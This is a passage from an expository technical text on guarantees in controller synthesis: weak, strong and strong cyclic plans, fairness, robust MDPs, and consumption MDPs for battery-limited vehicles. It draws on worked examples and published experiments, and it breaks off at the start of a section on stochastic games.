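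The highest probability of eventually reaching the dock is one from both *a* and *b*, so a query without a deadline cannot distinguish them. A query with a deadline can, such as `Pmax=? [ F<=1 "g" ]`, which computes the highest probability of reaching *g* within one step. Its value is 1 from *a* and 1/2 from *b*. Arrival by a fixed deadline has probability one only if it happens on every run, and a sure promise never needs more than *n* − 1 steps. On the pruned model, the value of the query with bound *n* − 1 is therefore exactly 1 from every state in the sure attractor and less than 1 from every other state. Computing the attractor directly gives the same answer without the risk of rounding errors.

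## A planner without probabilities: weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes courses of action from a model of their effects, developed the same three guarantees without using probabilities. In a *nondeterministic planning domain*, each action *a* in a state *s* has a set of possible next states, and the model doesn't specify how likely each one is. This set is Post(*s*, *a*) from the previous section. The attractor algorithms there use only these sets, so they work unchanged for planning domains.

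Classical planning assumes that every action has one outcome, so a plan is a fixed list of actions. When an action can have several outcomes, a plan has to be a strategy that chooses each action based on what has happened. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) distinguish three kinds of plan in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*.

- A *weak* plan has some chance of success, because at least one of its runs reaches the goal.
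- A *strong* plan reaches the goal on every run.
- A *strong cyclic* plan works by trial and error. Its runs may go round in circles, but they always keep a possibility of finishing, and they finish only at the goal.

*Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, a 1999 paper by Traverso and coauthors, defined weak, strong and strong cyclic plans in temporal logic. Cimatti and colleagues later gave algorithms for all three, proved the algorithms correct and complete, and built them into a planner called MBP.

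MBP is symbolic because planners rarely receive a list of states. A planning problem usually describes a state by yes-or-no facts, such as "the door is open", and thirty such facts can distinguish more than a billion states. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) note in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* that finding a strong cyclic plan takes time exponential in the length of this description in the worst case.

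### A parcel for the office upstairs

In this constructed example, a robot in a lobby must take a parcel to an office. The lift may be full, which leaves the robot in the lobby. A dark tunnel leads either to the office or to a storeroom whose door locks behind the robot. The robot can also cross a clean room.

| Place | Action | Possible next places |
|---|---|---|
| lobby | *lift* | upstairs, lobby |
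| lobby | *tunnel* | office, storeroom |
| lobby | *cross* | clean room |
| clean room | *leave* | office |
| upstairs | *walk* | office |

Whether a memoryless plan is weak, strong cyclic or strong depends on the graph of all places the robot can reach under the plan. The plan is weak if the graph has a path from the start to the goal. It is strong cyclic if every place in the graph has a path to the goal, and strong if the graph also has no cycle before the goal. A run of a strong plan never repeats a place, which gives the same deadline as the sure attractor.

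Crossing the clean room is a strong plan that takes two steps. Trying the lift until it has room and then walking is strong cyclic but not strong, because the plan can loop in the lobby. Taking the tunnel is only a weak plan, because it can lead to the storeroom, which has no path to the office.

Suppose the robot must never enter the clean room. The three definitions do not cover forbidden states, so the designer first deletes every action that might lead to one, as on the ledge. This removes *cross*, and with it the only strong plan from the lobby, which depended on passing through the clean room. That plan was possible because the clean room, unlike the fall from the ledge, is not a dead end. The best remaining guarantee is strong cyclic, which has no deadline.

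The deletion matters most for weak plans. Without it, taking a tunnel that could lead to either the office or the clean room would still be a weak plan, because one of its runs reaches the office without entering the clean room. Accepting such a plan is the joint reading of a constrained goal.

### What the fairness assumption says

The lift plan fails only on the run in which the lift is full every time. Planners exclude such runs by assuming *fairness*. Aminof and colleagues call a run *state-action fair* if, whenever it takes an action *a* in a state *s* infinitely often, it also moves from *s* to each possible outcome *t* by *a* infinitely often. The endless run in the lobby is unfair, because the robot tries the lift infinitely often and never gets upstairs. The run that ends in the storeroom is fair, because the robot enters the tunnel only once and the condition applies only to actions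 taken infinitely often.

For a memoryless plan in a finite model, three statements are equivalent:

1. Every state the plan can reach has a path to the goal under the plan.
2. Every fair run of the plan reaches the goal.
3. The plan reaches the goal with probability one, whatever fixed positive probabilities the possible outcomes have.

By the bridging lemma of the previous section, the first statement implies the third. To show that it also implies the second, suppose a fair run never reaches the goal, and let *I* be the set of states it visits infinitely often. This set is not empty, because the model is finite. In each state of *I* the plan takes the same action infinitely often, so by fairness every outcome of that action is also in *I*. Therefore no path under the plan can leave *I*. But the first statement gives a path from *I* to the goal, so the goal is in *I*, which contradicts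 the assumption that the run never reaches it.

If the first statement fails, some finite history leads to a state with no path to the goal. A run that follows this history and then cycles through the outcomes of each action is fair but never reaches the goal, so the second statement fails. The history also has positive probability, so the third statement fails.

A fair environment does not have to be random. A lift that has room on exactly every tenth attempt is fair, and the strong cyclic plan succeeds with it. A broken lift, like the broken cable in the first section, is not fair.

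Designers can also compute which fairness assumptions they need. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, start from a specification that no controller can meet. They remove as few of the environment's moves as possible, and then look for moves that the environment must make infinitely often if it has the chance infinitely often. For the parcel, the lift's arrival upstairs is the only such move. Finding a smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard in general, but for Büchi and co-Büchi goals their method finds, in polynomial time, a set from which no move can be dropped.

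In their example, a system has to grant every request eventually, but must not grant anything in the step after a *cancel* signal. This is impossible if the environment sends *cancel* all the time. Assuming that *cancel* never arrives makes the problem solvable, but this assumes too much, because the resulting controller could ignore the signal.

### Where fairness and probability disagree

For goals about the order of events, requiring success on all fair runs is stricter than requiring success with probability one. Aminof and colleagues show this with a shuttle between three places, *left*, *middle* and *right*. From *left* and *right* it always moves to *middle*, and from *middle* it moves to either side. The goal is to be at *left* twice, two steps apart.

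With any fixed positive probabilities, this happens with probability one, because each visit to *left* brings another chance. The run that repeats *left, middle, right, middle* forever never meets the goal, yet it is fair, since it leaves *middle* in both directions infinitely often. Fairness constrains only single transitions, whereas randomness also produces, with probability one, every finite pattern that keeps having a chance to occur. Conversely, a plan that succeeds on all fair runs succeeds almost surely, because those runs together have probability one.

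Aminof and colleagues found that three published planning algorithms, one of them by De Giacomo and Rubin themselves, do not account for the difference. These algorithms translate the goal into an automaton, combine it with the planning domain and look for a fair solution in the combined model. For the shuttle, the automaton must record whether the shuttle entered *middle* from *left*, so the combined model has a separate state for "in *middle*, coming from *left*". The alternating run always goes right from that state. This makes the run unfair in the combined model, although it is fair in the original domain, so the algorithm excludes it and reports a solution where none exists. The translation is correct under the probabilistic reading.

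Their corrected algorithm searches for a controller whose every run either meets the goal or is unfair. It takes time doubly exponential in the length of the goal, which they proved is unavoidable in general.

The alternating run also shows why the equivalence above is limited to memoryless plans. Suppose *middle* has a second action that leads to an exit, and the plan uses it only after the sequence *left, middle, left*. The plan reaches the exit with probability one, but on the alternating run it never uses that action. Aminof and colleagues state the equivalence for all plans with finite memory, but this example is an exception. The choice of reading does not affect whether a suitable plan exists, because if any plan reaches a target almost surely, some memoryless plan does too.

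### Probabilities known only within limits

In practice a designer often has estimates of the transition probabilities. A *robust MDP* gives each state and action an *uncertainty set* of probability distributions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this set as all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. At each step an adversary sees the controller's action and picks a distribution from the set, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. A promise holds if the controller has a single strategy that keeps it against every adversary.

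Let *p* be the probability that the lift has room. If *p* can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, *n* attempts in a row fail with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, even if the adversary changes *p* every time. The robot still gets upstairs with probability one, after at most ten attempts on average. If *p* can also be zero, the adversary can choose zero every time, and then the robot never gets upstairs.

In the case in between, *p* must be positive but may be as small as the adversary likes. If *p* is fixed, the robot succeeds with probability one. But *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) describes an adversary that lets the *i*-th attempt succeed with probability 2⁻ⁱ. The total probability of success is then about 0.71, as for the fading transmissions in the first section. With ε × 2⁻ⁱ instead, the total is at most ε, so the adversary can make the robot's chance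 of success as close to zero as it likes, but never zero.

| Possible values of *p* | *p* stays fixed | *p* may change at each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | probability one | probability one |
| above 0, up to 0.9 | probability one | possibly less than one |
| 0 to 0.9, including 0 | possibly zero | possibly zero |

The adversary needs unlimited memory to keep lowering *p*. The journal version, *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains*, shows that adversaries with finite memory cannot prevent success in this example. It also shows that whether probabilities are fixed or can change affects only one kind of yes-or-no reachability question, which asks whether the target is reached with probability one under every choice.

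*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) rules out shrinking probabilities by requiring the uncertainty sets to be closed. If every distribution in a closed set gives an outcome positive probability, then one of them gives it the smallest probability, which is therefore positive. This minimum can replace *p* in the bridging lemma.

Their calculations also show how much estimation error a guarantee can tolerate. A common uncertainty set contains all distributions within a distance *R* of the estimate that use only the estimate's outcomes, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. To eliminate an outcome with estimated probability *q*, the adversary must move *q* to other outcomes, which produces a distance of 2*q*. The lift plan's almost-sure guarantee therefore holds exactly when *R* < 2*q*. If *q* =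 1/2, it holds for any *R* below 1, but if *q* = 0.05, it already fails at *R* = 0.1, so a guarantee that relies on a rare outcome needs a precise estimate.

Asadi and colleagues also treat uncertainty sets that are not restricted to known outcomes, so the adversary can add outcomes as well as remove them. However small *R* is, such a set contains distributions that give the clean room a small positive probability, even for an action that has never led there. If every action has such a set, no action is safe and the safe region is empty. The lift plan also loses its almost-sure guarantee, because the adversary can give every attempt a small chance of ending in the storeroom. The restriction to known outcomes prevents both problems, but it assumes that the estimate includes every possible accident.

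### Algorithms for robust MDPs

The 2025 algorithm for almost-sure reachability repeats three steps.

1. Work backwards from the target to find the states from which the controller can reach it with positive probability, whatever the adversary does. All other states are hopeless.
2. Work backwards from the hopeless states to find those from which the adversary can reach them with positive probability, whatever the controller does.
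3. Remove all these states and every action that might lead to them. Stop when no hopeless states remain.

In the parcel example, *cross* has already been deleted, and *tunnel* leads to the office with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Only the storeroom is hopeless in the first pass, so the algorithm removes it and *tunnel*. In the second pass, the lobby has only *lift*. If *p* is at least 0.1, the lobby remains and the algorithm stops. If *p* may be zero, the lobby is now hopeless, and the almost-sure guarantee holds only from the office and the upstairs floor.

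For the usual distance-based sets, the conference version by Asadi and colleagues bounds the running time by order *n*⁴ for *n* states. Almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide, and a memoryless strategy is enough. The method extends to parity conditions, which assign each state a number and require the largest number seen infinitely often to be even. It still runs in polynomial time if the count of distinct numbers is fixed.

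The experiments used slippery grids of up to 80 by 80 cells and standard benchmarks of up to 10,000 states. An earlier method, which computes long-run averages, could handle 288 of the test problems. It solved 81 of them within a minute each, while the new algorithm solved 283. Part of the gap is because the earlier method computes a number, while the new one only has to produce a yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer is little help when no almost-sure plan exists. If *p* may be zero, waiting for the lift guarantees nothing, but *tunnel* guarantees a 0.4 probability of reaching the office. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the best guaranteed probability exactly for parity conditions and uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities. When the controller has no choices, a linear program finds the adversary's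 best response in polynomial time. Otherwise, the algorithm starts with any memoryless strategy, computes its guarantee, and switches to better actions until no single switch improves it.

At that point the strategy may still be poor. Suppose a robot must visit an office infinitely often, but its current strategy is to wait in the lobby and return there from the office. Both places have value zero, so going to the office once looks no better than waiting, although going there every time would meet the goal. The algorithm therefore also runs the almost-sure method among states of equal value, which finds such improvements.

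The algorithm needs only polynomial space, but its worst-case running time is exponential. A polynomial-time method would also solve stochastic parity games in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem. An alternative is to turn the robust MDP into an ordinary game in which the adversary chooses among the corners of each uncertainty set. When actions have many possible outcomes, the sets have so many corners that the new algorithm was ten to a hundred times faster on the largest problems both could solve. On grids with at most three outcomes per action, solving the game was about ten times faster.

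## A delivery vehicle that must not run out of charge

In the ledge and parcel examples, deleting a few actions made the controller safe. This does not work for a vehicle with a battery, because the same trip can be safe with a full battery and unsafe with a nearly empty one. The guarantees a controller can provide therefore depend on the vehicle's starting charge and battery capacity.

Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a model for such problems. A *consumption Markov decision process* is an MDP with a battery whose capacity is a whole number of units. Each action *a* in a state *s* consumes a fixed number of units, cost(*s*, *a*), which may be zero but not negative. Some states are chargers. The usual abbreviation, CMDP, also stands for *constrained* MDP, a different model that limits the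 average cost over all runs, so a single run may exceed the limit.

The charge, or *resource level*, changes with every action. If the vehicle has *e* units and takes action *a* in state *s*, its next charge is

- *e* − cost(*s*, *a*) if *s* is not a charger, and
- capacity − cost(*s*, *a*) if *s* is a charger.

A run is safe if the charge never falls below zero, so the vehicle may arrive at a charger with nothing left. The controller can always observe the vehicle's location and charge. The proofs also assume that every cycle consumes some charge, which is realistic because even an idling vehicle uses power.

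Charging in this model is instant and always complete. Blahoudek and colleagues justify this by noting that an electric vehicle typically stays plugged in until charging has finished. The model cannot represent a vehicle that recovers energy when it brakes downhill, because consumption cannot be negative.

### What each battery size allows

This example slightly simplifies one in the papers on consumption MDPs. A vehicle at a junction *s* should deliver a parcel to a customer *t*, who also has a charger. Half of all attempts end in a closed street, *u*, from which the vehicle has to return to the junction.

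| Place | Action | Units consumed | Next place |
|---|---|---|---|
| junction *s* | *recharge* | 2 | charger *r* |
| junction *s* | *deliver* | 5 | *t* with probability 1/2, *u* with 1/2 |
| charger *r* | *return* | 1 | *s* |
| customer *t* | *return* | 1 | *s* |
| closed street *u* | *return* | 3 | *s* |

A successful delivery attempt takes 5 units of charge, but the vehicle needs 10 units at the junction before it may try, because after a failure it must use 3 units to return to the junction and 2 more to reach the charger. The table below shows what the controller can guarantee if the vehicle starts at the junction with a full battery. Every guarantee about the delivery includes the safety constraint.

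| Capacity | Never run out | Deliver with positive probability | Deliver almost surely | Deliver surely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 3 to 9 | yes | no | no | no |
| 10 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 11 or more | yes | yes | yes | no |

With a capacity of 2, the vehicle can reach the charger once, but it comes back to the junction with 1 unit and is stuck there. With a capacity of 3, it can drive back and forth between the junction and the charger forever.

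With a capacity of 10, the vehicle can make one attempt if it starts at the junction with all 10 units. If the attempt fails, it returns to the junction with 2 units and reaches the charger with none. The road back from the charger uses 1 unit, so the vehicle then has at most 9 at the junction, which is too few for another attempt. The probability of delivery is therefore exactly 1/2. This probability cannot be guaranteed if a vehicle with the same capacity starts at the charger.

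With one more unit of capacity, the vehicle has an almost-sure guarantee instead of a single chance, because it returns from the charger with 10 units and can try again after every failure. No capacity, however large, gives a sure guarantee, because every attempt may end in the closed street.

If a vehicle with a capacity between 5 and 9 attempts the delivery anyway, it satisfies only the joint reading of the goal, because it delivers half the time and runs out of charge the other half.

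Beyond 11 units, a larger battery saves trips to the charger. With a capacity of 20, the vehicle arrives at the junction from the charger with 19 units. It has 11 after one failure and 3 after the next, so it gets two attempts before it has to recharge. Starting at the junction just after charging, it uses 14 units on average until the delivery, compared with 16 for a vehicle with a capacity of 11.

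### Why the controller has to know its charge

On the ledge, a memoryless strategy was enough for each of the three promises. The vehicle has two memoryless strategies without coin tosses, and both fail. If the controller always chooses *recharge* at the junction, it never delivers. If it always chooses *deliver*, a long enough series of failures empties the battery. Tossing a coin at the junction does not help, because the coin could still come up *deliver* every time and every attempt could fail.

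One remedy is to make the charge part of the state. Each state is then a pair of a place and a charge level, such as "at the junction with 11 units". An empty battery leads to a bad state, and the algorithms from the ledge example apply unchanged. With a capacity of 20 units, the four places become 84 pairs.

This number grows fast. If a designer measures a 60-kilowatt-hour battery in watt-hours, each place becomes 60,001 pairs, although the capacity takes only five digits to write. Each further digit makes the model ten times larger, so the method takes time exponential in the length of the input. Blahoudek and colleagues avoid this by computing one number for each place, the smallest charge with which the controller can keep the promise from there. One number is enough because extra charge never makes the promise harder to keep.

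### The smallest safe charge

Unlike the robot at *d*, the vehicle can't stay safe by standing still for ever, because idling uses power. It has to keep reaching chargers, so safety becomes a series of reachability tasks. The vehicle must get from its starting place to a charger on its initial charge, and then from each charger to another, or back to the same one, on a full battery.

The algorithm starts by putting every charger in a set *U* of useful chargers. For every place, it then computes the charge the vehicle needs to reach a charger in *U* in at least one step, whatever the outcomes of its actions.

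```
SAFE CHARGE
U := all chargers
repeat
    need(s) := ∞ for every state s
    repeat
        for every state s
            need(s) := the minimum over all actions a of
                cost(s, a) + the maximum over all t in Post(s, a) of
                    0 if t is in U, and need(t) otherwise
    until need no longer changes
    remove from U every charger r with need(r) > capacity
until U no longer changes
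safe(s) := 0 if s is in U, and need(s) otherwise
safe(s) := ∞ wherever this exceeds the capacity
```

The inner loop extends the sure attractor by counting the charge each action uses. It resembles the standard shortest-path computation for a road network, except that it assumes the worst outcome of every action. In the example, the junction gets the value 2 in the first round, because the road to *r* uses 2 units. In the second round, the closed street gets 5 and each charger gets 3. The action *deliver* would require 10 units at the junction, so it does not lower the value there.

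The inner loop takes at most as many rounds as there are states. A vehicle that follows the route using the least charge never visits the same place twice before it reaches a charger, because a cycle would waste charge.

The outer loop removes chargers from which the vehicle can't get to another charger in time. It removes both *r* and *t* if the capacity is 2 but keeps both if the capacity is 3 or more, since a vehicle that leaves either of them needs 3 units. Removing one charger can make others useless. In an example from Blahoudek and colleagues' 2021 paper, only one of four chargers is a trap at first, but two others depend on it, so the algorithm removes them in the next round.

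The result also shows which actions are safe at which charge. An action is safe if the charge covers its cost plus the largest safe charge among its possible outcomes. At the junction, *recharge* is safe from 2 units and *deliver* from 5 + 5 = 10. This rule replaces the pruning step from the ledge, because a strategy that takes only safe actions never runs out of charge. For safety alone, the controller needs no memory, since it can always take the action that requires the least charge.

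### Safe, with some chance of delivering

The next algorithm computes *x*(*s*), the smallest charge with which some strategy keeps every run safe and reaches the target with positive probability. The vehicle needs luck for this, but only on one run. For each action, the algorithm therefore picks one outcome to hope for. If that outcome occurs, the vehicle needs enough charge to continue towards the target. If any other outcome occurs, it only needs enough to survive. The value of an action is

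cost(*s*, *a*) + min over *t* of max( *x*(*t*), safe(*t*′) for all other outcomes *t*′ ),

where *t* and *t*′ range over Post(*s*, *a*). The algorithm begins with *x* = safe at the target and *x* = ∞ everywhere else, and in each round it sets *x*(*s*) to the lowest value among the actions of *s*. It then replaces values above the capacity by ∞ and all remaining values at chargers by 0, because a vehicle at a charger can always fill its battery. For the delivery vehicle with a capacity of 20, the rounds go as follows. The value at *t* is 0 throughout.

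| Round | *x*(*s*) | *x*(*r*) | *x*(*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 10 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

In round 1, the algorithm treats *deliver* as leading to the customer but reserves 5 units in case it leads to the closed street. In round 2, it calculates that a vehicle at the charger needs 1 + 10 = 11 units, which a full battery covers. A vehicle in the closed street can make another attempt without recharging if it has 13 units. In round 3, the algorithm finds that 2 units are enough at the junction, since the vehicle can go to the charger first. In round 4, it uses this result to update the requirement for the closed street, and the requirements don't change after that.

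With a capacity of 10, the calculation stops early. Round 1 again gives 10 at the junction, but the charger requires 11 units, which is now more than the battery holds, so *x*(*r*) stays infinite. The junction keeps its value of 10, which allows a single attempt from a full battery.

A shortest route to the target never visits the same charger twice, because the battery is equally full each time, and never repeats a state between two chargers. With *m* chargers among *n* states, the algorithm therefore finishes after at most *m* + (*m* + 1)(*n* − *m* + 1) rounds, which is 11 for the delivery vehicle.

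### Delivering with probability one

To deliver again and again, the vehicle needs another chance after each failure and each success. The algorithm for almost-sure Büchi goals runs the previous algorithm and looks for chargers where *x* is infinite. A vehicle that goes to one of these is no longer guaranteed to reach the target, so the algorithm stops counting them as chargers and starts again, recomputing the safe charges as well. It ends when the vehicle has a chance of reaching the target from every remaining charger.

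With a capacity of 10, the first pass removes *r*. That leaves *t* as the only charger in the second pass, and the vehicle can't be certain of reaching it from anywhere else on one charge. The customer's charger is then useless too, and the answer is no for every starting charge. With a capacity of 11 or more, both chargers remain after the first pass, and the almost-sure promise holds from the junction with as little as 2 units.

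The same strategy that gives a positive probability now gives probability one. Every safe run visits the remaining chargers infinitely often, since the battery would run out otherwise. The strategy has some path to the target from each of these chargers when the battery is full. The target therefore stays reachable from every pair of place and charge that can occur, so by the bridging lemma the vehicle reaches it at least once with probability one. Repeating the argument after each visit shows that the vehicle visits the target infinitely often with probability one.

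A vehicle that has to reach the target only once must still be safe after its delivery, whereas on the ledge we could treat the dock as absorbing and ignore what happened afterwards. If the customer had no charger, a vehicle that arrived with 1 unit would deliver the parcel but be stranded on the way back. Blahoudek and colleagues solve this by redirecting every action at the target to a new charging state and making each one consume the target's safe charge, which would be 3 units for a customer without a charger. Reaching the target almost surely in the original model is then the same as visiting the new state infinitely often in the modified one.

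### Storing the strategy as intervals

At the junction, the strategy chooses *recharge* with 2 to 9 units and *deliver* with 10 or more. To find these two intervals, the algorithm records the new value and the action responsible whenever the value of a place drops. In the example, it records *deliver* at 10 in round 1 and *recharge* at 2 in round 3. Later entries apply only to lower charges, so they never change a route to the target that the algorithm found earlier.

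While driving, the controller finds the interval that contains its current charge and takes the action assigned to that interval. It tracks the charge with a counter, which needs 16 bits for a capacity of 60,000. Textbooks usually represent a strategy with memory as a machine with a separate state for each value it must remember, which would require at least 60,000 states here.

This is also why the algorithms run in polynomial time even when the capacity has many digits. The bounds on the number of rounds depend on the number of places and chargers, not on the capacity. Each round consists of additions and comparisons, whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of digits. The bounds on the number of rounds also keep the list of intervals short, because each round adds at most one interval per place.

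### Energy MDPs

An older way to model a battery is the *energy MDP*, in which each transition adds a positive or negative number to a counter. A vehicle can then gain a little charge anywhere, for example from a solar panel or driving downhill. In the standard version, the counter has no upper limit.

This freedom makes the problem much harder. Suppose a vehicle gains 1 unit for every minute in the sun and needs a million units for its next trip. It must repeat the same cycle a million times, and an algorithm that works backwards one step at a time needs about a million rounds. In a consumption MDP, a single visit to a charger fills the battery, so repeating a cycle to build up charge is never worthwhile.

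Keeping the counter above zero is closely related to *mean-payoff games*. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) defines these as games in which two players move a token along the edges of a finite graph, with a number on each edge and each player choosing the moves from some of the vertices. The first player wants the long-run average of the numbers to be high, and the second wants it to be low. Both have optimal memoryless strategies, which lead the token into a cycle that repeats forever. If the first player can ensure that every such cycle has a total of at least zero, some finite starting charge lasts forever. If not, the second player can repeat a cycle with a negative total until any starting charge is gone. In an energy MDP, chance is the second player, because the safety constraint must hold for every possible series of outcomes.

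For decades nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games. The best known algorithms either took time proportional to the size of the numbers in the game, or were randomised and somewhat faster than exponential. Blahoudek and colleagues therefore wrote in 2020 that polynomial-time synthesis for energy MDPs would require a theoretical breakthrough, and presented consumption MDPs as a way around this.

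New algorithms appeared in the autumn of 2026. Dorfman and Zwick mention one from OpenAI that solves mean-payoff games in quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists it with algorithms for stochastic and parity games. In late November, Kalai (2026) reported a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024) note in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* that mean-payoff games are a special case of stochastic mean-payoff games, the case without random moves.

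This removes the theoretical obstacle to keeping an energy counter above zero in polynomial time. However, a polynomial bound does not guarantee that the new method can handle a model the size of a city, whereas experiments of that size exist for consumption MDPs.

### Driving through Manhattan

Blahoudek and colleagues (2020) modelled an electric vehicle in Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street. Intersections are states, and those near real fast-charging stations are chargers. The vehicle always reaches the next intersection in the chosen direction, but the energy it uses on the way is random. The researchers estimated this consumption from travel-time data and reduced it to three possible values per street. Each action in the model consumes a fixed amount of energy, so they represented each street by three intermediate states, one for each value, and the vehicle enters one of them at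 random.

The model has 7,378 states and 8,473 actions. The vehicle had to visit a set of 100 randomly chosen targets infinitely often with probability one and never run out of charge. The researchers also built a version with the charge in the state, which had 527,475 states at a capacity of 95, about 71 times as many. The running time of their program, FiMDP, levelled off at capacities above 95, while the time for the enlarged model kept growing. The comparison favours the enlarged model, because the researchers timed only the search for its end components, not the remaining steps.

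The safety guarantee in this model holds even if consumption on every street is the highest of the three values. The controller therefore has to plan for heavy traffic all the way to the next charger, however unlikely that is. The guarantee does not cover a jam that pushes consumption above the highest value.

A second experiment, inspired by NASA's Mars 2020 mission, tested how large a model FiMDP could handle. In the model, a helicopter accompanies a rover and has to recharge at it, and the terrain makes the rover's movements random. The state records the positions of both vehicles, so a grid with *n* cells on each side has *n*⁴ states. FiMDP solved the model with 160,000 states in at most seven minutes on a desktop computer, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states.

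### The comparison with Storm

The 2021 paper compares FiMDP with Storm. In the test problems, an underwater vehicle moves through a grid of 10, 20 or 50 cells on each side. It can move in each direction using little power, with the risk that ocean currents push it off course, or using much more power, with a certain outcome. Blahoudek and colleagues tested each grid with five battery capacities between one and ten times the side length, for 15 problems in all. Storm has no special method for batteries, so its models included the charge in the state. The largest of these models has up to about 1.25 million pairs of cell and charge, whereas FiMDP works with 2,500 cells.

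FiMDP was faster than Storm on all but the small problems, where Storm was faster because it is written in efficient C++ and FiMDP in Python. Storm's models, unlike FiMDP's, grow with the battery's capacity, so the results reflect the two ways of modelling a battery more than the quality of the programs.

### A promise that takes too long

The algorithms minimise the starting charge and ignore time. When two actions require the same charge, the basic version picks one at random, even if one is much slower. Blahoudek and colleagues give a small example in which two actions consume the same amount and both reach the target almost surely from the same starting charge. One takes exactly two steps, while the other succeeds in only one of ten trials and takes 20 steps on average.

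They propose two remedies. The *goal-leaning* rule breaks ties in favour of the action whose hoped-for outcome is most likely. It does not help if the unreliable action also uses less charge, because then there is no tie. The *threshold* rule handles this case by ignoring hoped-for outcomes below a chosen probability when it first computes the strategy. A second computation without the threshold covers lower charge levels, where the vehicle's best option may be an action whose hoped-for outcome is unlikely. The vehicle then takes the reliable action when it has enough charge and the one that uses less charge when it does not.

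The researchers tested these rules with the underwater vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with one charger and one target, and simulated each strategy 10,000 times.

| Strategy | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| basic | more than 200 |
| goal-leaning | 51.27 |
| goal-leaning, threshold 0.3 | 19.53 |
| goal-leaning, threshold 0.5 | 15.00 |

None of the basic strategy's 10,000 simulations reached the target within 200 steps, although the strategy eventually reaches it with probability one. All four strategies have the same guarantee. With the threshold at 0.5, the vehicle used the powerful, reliable movements almost all the time.

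Neither rule always finds the fastest strategy. In another of their examples, both choose an action that takes 2⅔ steps on average when 2 are possible. The user must also choose a threshold that suits the model. Computing the average times exactly would avoid this, but the researchers knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for such quantities in consumption MDPs.

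## A runner facing a snowball thrower: promises against an opponent

The delivery vehicle faced only random events. A drone that someone is trying to intercept also faces an opponent, so each guarantee must hold whatever the opponent does. What the controller can guarantee depends on whether the two sides take turns or move at the same time.

### Taking turns

In a *turn-based stochastic game*, every state belongs to the controller, the opponent or chance. The controller and the opponent choose the next state from the states they own, and in chance states it is drawn at random with known probabilities. An MDP is a game without opponent states, if we split each action into the controller's choice and the random outcome that follows. As in a robust MDP, the controller needs one strategy that keeps the promise against every strategy of the opponent. The opponent may therefore know the controller's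 strategy and the whole history, but cannot predict coin tosses.

The attractor algorithms from the ledge example still work, but the condition for adding a state to the set *R* now depends on which player moves from it. For almost-sure reachability, *W* is again the set that the run must not leave.

| Who moves | Sure attractor | Positive attractor | Almost-sure reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| controller | some next state in *R* | some next state in *R* | some next state in *R* |
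| opponent | all next states in *R* | all next states in *R* | all next states in *R* |
| chance | all next states in *R* | some next state in *R* | some next state in *R*, and all in *W* |

The first two columns are the sure and positive predecessor operators from *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*. The third is from *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024). It belongs inside the same nested loop as in the ledge example. The three columns differ only in the chance row. Even for the weakest promise, all of an opponent state's next states must be in *R*, because an opponent who can avoid *R* may do so every time.

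A fair opponent cannot. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (2022) assumes that some of the opponent's moves are fair in the same sense as the lift. A state with such a move into *R* then follows the chance rule.

The loop that computes the safe region now removes a controller state if none of its next states are in the set, and an opponent or chance state if any of its next states are outside the set.

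The rules for sure promises and for the safe region treat opponent and chance states alike, so the answers stay the same if the opponent controls every chance state. Making this change in an MDP gives the game from the first section, in which an adversary picks every random outcome and the controller can keep a sure promise exactly when it can win.

The takeover does change the other promises. In state *b* on the ledge, for example, it lowers the probability of reaching the dock from one to zero. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that from every state in a turn-based game without chance, either the controller surely reaches the target or the opponent can keep the probability of reaching it at zero.

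### Why "arbitrarily close to one" adds nothing when the sides take turns

Limit-sure and almost-sure reachability coincide in MDPs, and de Alfaro and colleagues show that they also coincide in finite turn-based games. If the controller has no almost-sure strategy from some state, the opponent has a single deterministic, memoryless strategy that keeps the probability of reaching the target below one, whatever the controller does. Fixing this strategy turns the game into a finite MDP, where some controller strategy attains the highest probability of reaching the target. This maximum, *q*, is therefore below one, so the controller cannot guarantee a probability of at least 1 − ε for every ε > 0.

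The controller needs no memory or coin tosses. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2012) contrasts this with games in which both sides move at once, where the controller may need to randomise and may have no optimal strategy. According to *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018), limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide for parity conditions in turn-based games, but can differ when a second parity condition must hold surely.

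### Hide or run

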